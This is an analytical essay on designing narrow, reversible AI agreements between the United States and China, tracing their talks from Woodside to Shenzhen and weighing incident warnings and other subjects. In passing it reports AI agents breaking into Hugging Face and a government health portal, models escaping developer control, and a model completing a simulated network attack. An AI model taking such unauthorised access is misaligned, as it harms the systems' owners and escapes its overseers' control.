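# Reversible, limited international agreements on AI: how to design them and whether they survive rivalry and suspension

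## What limited, reversible arrangements are and why rivals consider them

A limited, reversible arrangement on artificial intelligence is an understanding between states that covers a narrow issue, runs for a stated time, and lets each side stop without lasting loss. It can be a treaty or an unwritten promise. These arrangements matter most for the United States and China, which have the most capable AI systems and are rivals. Neither is likely to permanently give up its freedom to develop the technology, yet an accident or attack involving either country's systems could harm both.

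Suppose two rival governments agree to warn each other of serious AI incidents for one year, through the sort of channel that Washington and Beijing took up in 2026. A warning might concern a model that has slipped out of its developer's control, or the theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that let anyone who holds them run it). The two sides exchange notices for four months, then fall out over tariffs. Neither has broken the AI agreement, but one of them is looking for contacts to cut. The warnings might continue, stop for a while or stop for good, depending partly on the terms the two sides agreed.

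### The vocabulary of leaving

The agreement in this example is *bounded* because it covers one subject, has two parties, lasts twelve months and states those limits in advance. It is also *reversible*, because a government that stops sending notices returns to roughly its earlier position, with losses it could have estimated when it signed. An arrangement can have one property without the other. An agreement between two states to exchange a single safety technique is bounded but not reversible, because neither state can make the other forget the technique. A state can lift a cap on the computing power its developers use, but it cannot recover the months it spent under the cap. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, even for something as modest as a warning line.

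There are four ways in which performance can stop, and diplomats' choice among them makes a practical difference.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Some or all obligations halt for a time while the arrangement continues to exist | One government sends no notices for three months, but both still treat the agreement as in force |
| Withdrawal | One party leaves permanently, usually after a notice period | One government gives sixty days' notice and then leaves |
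| Expiry | The arrangement ends on a date fixed in advance | The year runs out and nobody renews |
| Termination | The arrangement ends for all parties, by joint decision or on a condition in its text | In the seventh month both governments agree to scrap it |

Parties can also loosen a limit without ending it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power used to train an AI system, and calls the test for raising the cap a relaxation condition. Raising the cap far enough in effect terminates the agreement. Finke reviewed comparable treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

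The legal form of an agreement also affects what happens when a state breaks it. A state that breaks a binding treaty violates international law, which gives the other parties legal grounds to respond. A political commitment, such as a joint statement or a declaration, creates only expectations, so a government that drops one breaks no law, though it may lose reputation and whatever the other side was giving in return. Political commitments are also quicker to make. An American president can issue one without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, and the next president can abandon it just as easily.

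Treaties are harder to leave partly because the law presumes against withdrawal when the text doesn't mention it. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty with no exit provision unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 lets a state cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but only under narrow conditions, so a government that wants the option to leave should negotiate an exit provision.

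Whether an agreement is a treaty may matter less between great powers. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI agreement could not switch off each other's data centres, and concludes that reputation would then be their main reason to comply, even with a treaty.

### Why rivals race, and how they can stop

Rivals can consider narrow agreements because some outcomes are bad for everyone. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, names four dangers that recur in otherwise very different national policies: cyber escalation, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also says that states nearly always start with practical risk reduction and build outward, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety, but it gives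 this history in one sentence without arguing for it. The list of dangers is better supported, since the piece ties it to laws and frameworks that governments have already adopted.

The *security dilemma* is one reason shared danger does not produce restraint by itself. When a state strengthens its defences, a neighbour cannot see its intentions and has to judge by its capabilities, so the neighbour strengthens its own defences. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up spending more and feeling less safe, even if neither wanted a fight.

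Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Policies such as tighter export controls on chips implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement. If that is right, no benchmark result will reassure American officials enough to slow down, and each new control gives Beijing another reason to hurry.

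In a *prisoner's dilemma* over AI, two states each decide whether to hold back a dangerous line of development or press on. Both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but each does best by pressing on while the other holds back, and worst by holding back alone. Pressing on is therefore better for each state whatever the other does, so if they choose only once, both will race and end up worse off than if both had held back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers along these lines. Under Gan's assumptions about what each country values, joint restraint benefits both, but each could still gain from a secret advance.

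How tempting it is to cheat depends on what the agreement covers. A government that receives warnings from others but hides its own incidents gains a little and avoids some embarrassment, but one that secretly trains a far stronger model during a pause might gain a great deal.

States, however, rarely choose only once. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), treated arms control as a form of cooperation between potential enemies. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), set out the conditions under which such cooperation can work. A government that expects to deal with the same rival again has to weigh what it gains by cheating now against the cooperation it will lose later. Each side can then keep performing as long as the other does, without trusting the other's good will, provided it can notice cheating soon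 enough to respond. Gan points out that cooperation on a pause between two leading powers would also be easier because the shared stake is large and there are few players.

Two limits of this logic bear directly on short AI agreements. If both sides know when an agreement ends, neither has future cooperation to lose on the last day, so each may cheat then, and each may cheat a little earlier because it expects the other to. The usual remedy is a real prospect of renewal. The second limit is harder to fix. Repetition deters cheating only if there is a next round in which to retaliate, and one secret advance in AI might leave the rival unable to respond. Here Gan draws on work by Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas (2000), who showed that conflict can break out even between well-informed parties, because an advantage won today carries over into the future. A long future therefore makes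 both cooperation and winning early more valuable. Even where Gan's model can support cooperation, a mutual race is also a stable outcome.

### What makes AI a hard subject

AI is advancing so quickly that a limit naming a particular level of capability could be obsolete by its first review. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capabilities index. The leading score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when developers introduced step-by-step reasoning, compared with 6 points a year for models without it. Finke expects governments' views of AI's risks and benefits to shift faster than their views in other policy areas, and takes this as a reason for them to insist on a way out.

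Unlike missiles, which governments own, the leading AI models come from companies. A government that promises restraint on AI is therefore promising that it can make all of its developers comply. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* lists both large Chinese technology firms, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese firms also let anyone download their best models. No diplomatic procedure can recall a downloaded model, so even a reversible agreement could not undo a breach of this sort.

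Civilian and military uses of AI run on the same systems, so an arms controller would worry about the same product that a firm sells to office workers. This makes AI different from warheads, which inspectors can count. One example is Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint test by the British AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on developing working attacks from given software vulnerabilities, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed the full 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards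 did not interfere.

The last difficulty is that the two leading states are close in AI capability. The most recent estimates, from late 2026, put Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones. That range comes from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* and from Epoch's comparison of one leading model from each country. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Epoch's comparison in November 2026, along with the suggestion that the gap could grow to nine months.

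Estimates of America's AI lead over China have been fairly steady when measured in months, but headlines have swung much more. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen, in data that run to December 2025. In April 2026 CAISI tested a leading Chinese model and put it about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. By July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was reporting that Kimi K3 might have eliminated the gap. In October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* carried a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of just 3 percent, but that figure compares scores on one benchmark, 81.1 against 83.4, and does not measure the gap in months. The estimates in months are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk and Tom's Hardware both rely on Epoch. They may also slightly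 understate the American lead, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

For an agreement, the gap that matters may be the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, rather than today's gap, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. Part of China's progress comes from following American work, including distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk estimates that without this China would be thirteen to fourteen months behind, and infers that the United States could regulate its own industry without necessarily needing a deal with Beijing. Gan's explanation for the same effect is that a follower that learns from the leader slows down as it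 catches up, because it has less left to learn. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, but both figures are assumed for the scenario rather than measured.

Even if ChinaTalk is right about the lead, acting alone leaves the other country's systems unrestrained. In Gan's model, some domestic rules that lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe raise the risk worldwide when the follower keeps racing. A lead of six or seven months is also shorter than a one-year agreement. Under more pessimistic assumptions, a leader that complied while the follower cheated could lose its position before the agreement expired, so it would want to be able to leave early.

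### The dispute over easy exit

A state that cannot predict how dangerous or profitable AI will be in two years has good reason to refuse a permanent limit, but may accept one it can easily leave. Finke adds that states are more likely to violate an agreement if it leaves them too little control over their own affairs. An exit clause gives a dissatisfied government an alternative to cheating. The other side would much prefer a formal withdrawal to a hidden data centre, because notice gives it time to react.

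Critics can reply that a promise a government can drop with little consequence commits it to very little. If both governments keep to the limit only for as long as they would have without an agreement, the agreement has changed nothing. It may even do harm if one side slows down in earnest while the other prepares to leave. Companies would also plan for the limit to end, and neither government would give up anything valuable for a commitment that might end within months.

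Both sides have a point, but the critics' argument proves less than it seems to. No court can force a great power to keep a treaty it has decided to abandon, so a permanent treaty doesn't provide the assurance that critics find missing in a temporary one. Gan cites Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties, which holds that such agreements work when their own terms make it worthwhile to join and comply. By that standard, the wording of the exit clause matters less than whether each party gains more by staying than by leaving, and whether the other can see a departure coming in time to respond. An incident line easily meets both conditions, because it takes little effort to maintain and neither side falls far behind if the other stops answering. A cap on frontier development might meet neither, so the critics' argument is much stronger against ambitious limits than against modest ones.

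### What counts as survival

An arrangement can survive a quarrel in three senses. In the most demanding sense, the parties keep their obligations, so the two governments in the tariff dispute would still send their notices on time. In a weaker sense, they stop sending notices but stay in contact, and their officials still answer each other's calls and know whom to ring in an emergency. In the third sense, everything stops for, say, five months, and then the parties resume the arrangement on the old terms or something close to them.

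Each sense of survival needs its own evidence. It is hard to tell whether the parties have kept their obligations, because a warning line might carry no warnings either because nothing happened or because both governments are hiding incidents. Contact is easier to observe, but officials can meet regularly without telling each other anything. A return to the agreement after a suspension can be judged only afterwards, and if the break was long enough, the parties may have a new agreement under the old name.

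The weaker standard is also not enough for some subjects, such as a cap on training. If the cap lapses and only the phone line between the two governments still works, both sides resume the training it limited and keep only the means to negotiate another cap. An incident line that falls out of use but still works, by contrast, gives them most of what they wanted from it.

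## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2023

The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2024, let them lapse in 2025 and resumed them in 2026. Neither government announced a suspension or a withdrawal. When the talks resumed, different officials were in charge, and the two governments called them by different names. The record is a rough test of whether narrow cooperation on AI can resume after a lapse.

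### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, they agreed there to launch an official dialogue on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals. The two countries agreed to build such an incident channel in 2026, almost three years after the summit.

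US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued separate readouts and produced no joint statement, specific project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Explanations of the failure differ. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics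 and trade. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the problem was more fundamental, because Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Choosing more suitable participants would fix the problem that MacCarthy and Schonander describe. It would do little about the one Sullivan describes, since engineers can suspect a trap as easily as diplomats can. The public evidence doesn't show which problem mattered more, and nearly all of it comes from Americans. Fudan University describes the same meeting as an in-depth discussion of risks and governance.

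The Americans also disagree about how seriously Beijing took the danger. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials found loss of control a bit abstract and not very relevant to how AI was spreading in China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that they were as ignorant of the risks as they claimed. If Remler is right, China's position in 2024 was partly a bargaining tactic, and Beijing's view needed to change less in 2026 than the Geneva talks suggested.

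The presidents made more progress in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it is narrower than the deal the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control also includes the sensors, warning systems and communications that inform a launch decision, and a state could use AI in all of them while still leaving the decision to a person.

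MacCarthy and Schonander add that the Lima statement was not a formal agreement, and that neither president made his own restraint depend on the other's. Each had his own reasons for thinking it wise to keep humans in charge, and the governments negotiated only when and where to say so. This parallel restraint needed no inspectors, and neither side had to give up a weapon it wanted, which may be why it was possible six months after the Geneva talks had produced nothing. Sullivan valued it mainly as a start that showed the two governments "could actually do something on AI".

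### The lapse and the return

Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem very interested. The change of administration was enough to stop the talks without anyone breaking a promise, because nothing in them obliged a new president to hold another round. Asia Times cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the talks then in preparation would be the first official US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. About 28 months passed between the Geneva round and the next one.

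Some contact continued outside government. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, participants in a long-running series of unofficial dialogues ran scenario exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, building on what the presidents had said in Lima. Such meetings keep specialists in touch and the subject under discussion, but scholars cannot pass on official warnings.

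The return to talks began in the spring of 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Within weeks, officials told the Los Angeles Times about quiet discussions on reviving the emergency channel, ahead of Trump's state visit to Beijing in May.

The two governments described the result of that visit differently. AFP reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol", particularly to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. In remarks published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue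 between governments, and did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

Little followed for two months, except that Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced few details.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese outlet UDN nonetheless counts the meeting as the first round of the new dialogue. The Americans proposed an alert system there for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

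The 2026 dialogue is therefore more a replacement for the Geneva talks than a resumption of them. In 2024, foreign-policy and technology officials ran the American side. The heads of the trade talks now run both sides, although MacCarthy and Schonander had warned that the Geneva discussion went wrong on trade.

### The terms of September 2026

Xi visited Washington a few days later. Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages from both.

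| | White House fact sheet, 25 September | Chinese State Council statement, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
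| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two accounts match closely in substance but differ in terminology. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term specialists usually reserve for systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI". The difference is probably harmless while both governments mean the same technology. It could cause trouble if an official took "SI incident" in the specialists' sense and decided that an ordinary system's failure did not qualify.

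The remaining differences are small. The White House described the dialogue as if it already existed, while the State Council described an agreement to create it. The White House's phrase "by November" would also have allowed a meeting in October.

The two governments have a larger disagreement about where the dialogue should lead. On 28 September Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral talks as one path among others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The governments can meet without settling this, but it would matter once one of them proposed bringing in other countries.

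Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the two countries might not be able to agree on much more than these limited results. His reason, given at a panel covered by the American state broadcaster VOA, was that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

On 10 November, Bessent added some detail to the September terms when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what he expected from the next summit. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to prepared remarks reported by Reuters in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Another purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding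 between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The understanding is broader than Lima's, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear because Bessent described it in several ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target,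 while the last might require only that a general approve the campaign in which the drone flies.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding. According to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz), the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The ministry's statement is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

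The leaders could make written commitments when they wanted to. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). For military AI, the public has only one American official's account of a conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

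Whether the promised November exchange took place is unconfirmed. In the autumn, VOA expected it around or during the APEC summit. On 24 November, after the summit had ended, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it as planned for that month. UDN reported that it was planned for 27 November and that officials were preparing it through the trade consultations. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, but the preparations for a separate meeting suggest that their governments did not count that as the promised exchange.

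There is also no public sign that the incident channel is operating. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. They might keep an active channel quiet, but Beijing has publicised other contacts promptly. Beijing announced a farm-trade working group's first meeting the day after it ended, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

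### What the two governments have left open

Neither government has said publicly which events would require a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

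The choice between these tests would have mattered in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the break-in under Triolo's test, but under Chan's it could have argued that a break-in at one American company did too little damage to count.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning line suits accidents better, because a government that ordered an attack has no reason to report it. A government might still use the line to deny responsibility for an attack someone else carried out.

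It is also unknown who would answer alerts. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a treasury secretary is unlikely to be available for this at all hours. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, housed in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. He also points out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, so that it has warnings to pass on.

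Even with staff in place, the governments would have to decide what a warning contains. Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. A notice that an unnamed model has escaped from an unnamed laboratory gives the recipient very little to act on. A detailed notice might reveal an unpatched weakness or the model's capabilities. Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

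The September terms also have no end date, notice period or rule on suspension, so they limit the dialogue's subject and parties but not its duration. The same two governments have written dates into other deals. In their trade truce of November 2025, the United States agreed to keep its higher tariffs on China suspended until 10 November 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). On AI, a government can skip a meeting or leave a message unanswered without breaking any written term, and the other side has no agreed way to tell whether the talks have paused or ended. The talks faded out in much the same way in 2025.

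### Shared alarm or a general thaw

Mythos could explain why the talks resumed, but so could the improvement in relations between Trump and Xi, which began months before Mythos became known.

The evidence for alarm is strongest on the American side. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the discussions before the Beijing summit. Sullivan, who had watched the Trump team ignore the subject, said its attitude had changed within a few weeks. MacCarthy and Schonander also treat Anthropic's announcement as the turning point. Bessent's early emphasis on non-state actors is also consistent with alarm, since a model that finds security holes would be dangerous in criminals' hands.

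Beijing's motives are less clear. Remler says that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that Chinese laboratory leaders had complained for months about lacking computing power. That sounds more like fear of falling behind than of an accident. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

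Improving relations better explain the Chinese side. In May 2026 the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Guo later called the AI dialogue integral to that relationship, the closest Beijing has come to giving its reason. The two militaries also held maritime safety talks in Shanghai in November and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

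Better relations alone were probably not enough, though. The trade truce came five months before Mythos, and no official AI talks took place in between. The think tank CFR also observed that the Board of Trade, which came out of the May summit, seemed to exclude AI and advanced chips. Mythos therefore seems the likelier reason that Washington changed its mind in the spring of 2026, while better relations made possible the summit where it could raise the subject and made China willing to discuss it. Both causes were present in this single case, so a firmer answer would require a similar alarm while relations were poor.

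The sequence also includes only one lapse, caused by a change of American administration, so it is weak evidence about what a crisis would do. Relations came under a milder strain in November 2026. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's own Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The next day, Guo accused Washington of "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. There was also a spying scandal at the time around Jensen Huang, until recently head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

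The presidents met anyway and, by Bessent's account, agreed on something new. Their meeting shows that leaders can quarrel over chips and still discuss AI safety in the same week. It is weaker evidence that the incident channel would survive such a quarrel, because neither country is known to have used it. The record is even weaker evidence about limits on AI development, because nothing the two countries have agreed since 2023 restricts how powerful a model either may build.

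## Choosing what the arrangement covers and what it leaves out

Some subjects for an AI agreement are so uncontroversial that agreeing on them changes little, and the one that would reduce the danger most may be one that neither government will discuss. Four tests help negotiators choose a subject.

### Four tests for a subject

A good subject for an agreement benefits both sides, whichever is ahead. The United States leads in AI today, but that could change while an agreement is in force, and a government will avoid a deal it expects to regret if the lead changes. Preventing accidents usually benefits both sides regardless of who leads. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall,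 Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of a leader sharing technology in its own interest, since both countries stood to gain from preventing an accidental escalation.

The agreement should also reveal little sensitive knowledge. The early links met this condition because American experts could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked. Safety knowledge is harder to separate from sensitive knowledge in AI, because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The percentages are illustrative, and there is no agreed way to measure how much safer a model has become. Some American politicians doubt that any exchange would stay this limited. Senator Richard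 Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI channel with China would probably involve intellectual property theft.

Each government must also be able to see whether the other is keeping its promises. The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking did not make this possible. Both governments promised not to steal trade secrets by computer "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to hold four meetings a year is much easier to check, but less valuable.

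Finally, the two governments must be able to keep the subject separate from their other disputes. In August 2022 China suspended unrelated military, law-enforcement and climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

A subject that fails one of these tests may still be usable. If only one side gains, negotiators can pair the subject with a concession on something else. If cooperating on it would reveal too much, they can narrow it, for example by discussing how to organise a test without sharing the questions. If compliance is hard to observe, they can still include the subject where cheating would gain a state little, but not where one secret breach could decide the rivalry. Careful drafting helps least with links to other disputes, because either government can connect two issues whenever it likes.

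### What experts consider safe and feasible

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperating with a rival on four kinds of technical work: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, written protocols and best practices, shared infrastructure such as software or computing clusters, and evaluations of what a model can do. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or create an opening for sabotage.

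| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Creates an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

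Protocols are the best subject for such an arrangement because writing them mostly means agreeing on how to state what the parties already know. Examples include a shared definition of an AI incident and general standards for protecting model weights. The main danger is that states sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own companies.

A method for verifying how much computing power went into a training run does not help anyone build a better model. But designing one may require examining a rival's chips closely, and either side could hide a flaw in the method that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

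Evaluations are riskier because testers try to draw out the most that a model can do, and their techniques can also improve the model. For instance, telling a language model to think step by step is useful in testing, but it also raises the model's performance on many tasks. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber attacks also contain expert knowledge about those attacks. Tests for biased or false answers mostly avoid this problem.

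These ratings are the authors' judgement, and none of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution. They also cover only the risks of cooperation, so protocols may score well partly because they accomplish little. The risk rating for evaluations may be too low, since it dates from April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an American executive order in June 2026 set up a process for testing advanced cyber capabilities in which the benchmark would be secret. The US government is unlikely to share with China a benchmark that it keeps from its own public.

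Governments may be unable to agree even on a subject that gives nothing away. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 people to score twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on unofficial AI safety dialogues. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix holes in open-source software. The dialogue group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the highest-scoring topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. The respondents came from Kimmel's contacts and referrals, so their scores are informed opinions and shouldn't be read as reliable probabilities.

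Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also considers the misuse of AI by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 government and company documents that the two countries had produced for their own audiences. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on an executive order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump has since revoked. Similar wording can also hide different aims. Kimmel notes that Xi Jinping has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", but a government can use such words to mean protecting users or protecting its own technology from foreigners.

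### Four subjects put to the tests

#### Incident warning

Both governments would benefit from incident warnings, because a model that escapes in one country can do damage in the other. Beijing may learn more from them at first, because Washington would have more to admit. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American systems, including an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health portal, as VOA reported. The governments can limit what a warning reveals by agreeing on its contents in advance.

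It is harder to observe whether a country reports incidents as agreed, because silence on the line could mean either that there were no incidents or that they went unreported. But the incidents that matter most to the other country are those that affect it, and it has some chance of noticing them itself. Officials can also send test messages to check that someone answers.

Warnings may be difficult to separate from a wider quarrel. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A hotline for AI warnings could fail in the same way. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The most serious warnings would therefore be the most exposed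 to bad relations between those leaders.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* treats a light but formal warning mechanism as relatively achievable. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren would support this mechanism with routine work in which officials agree on definitions, exchange information and review incidents afterwards. If the officials on both sides already knew one another, they might be less likely to read a warning as a political signal.

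#### Testing methods

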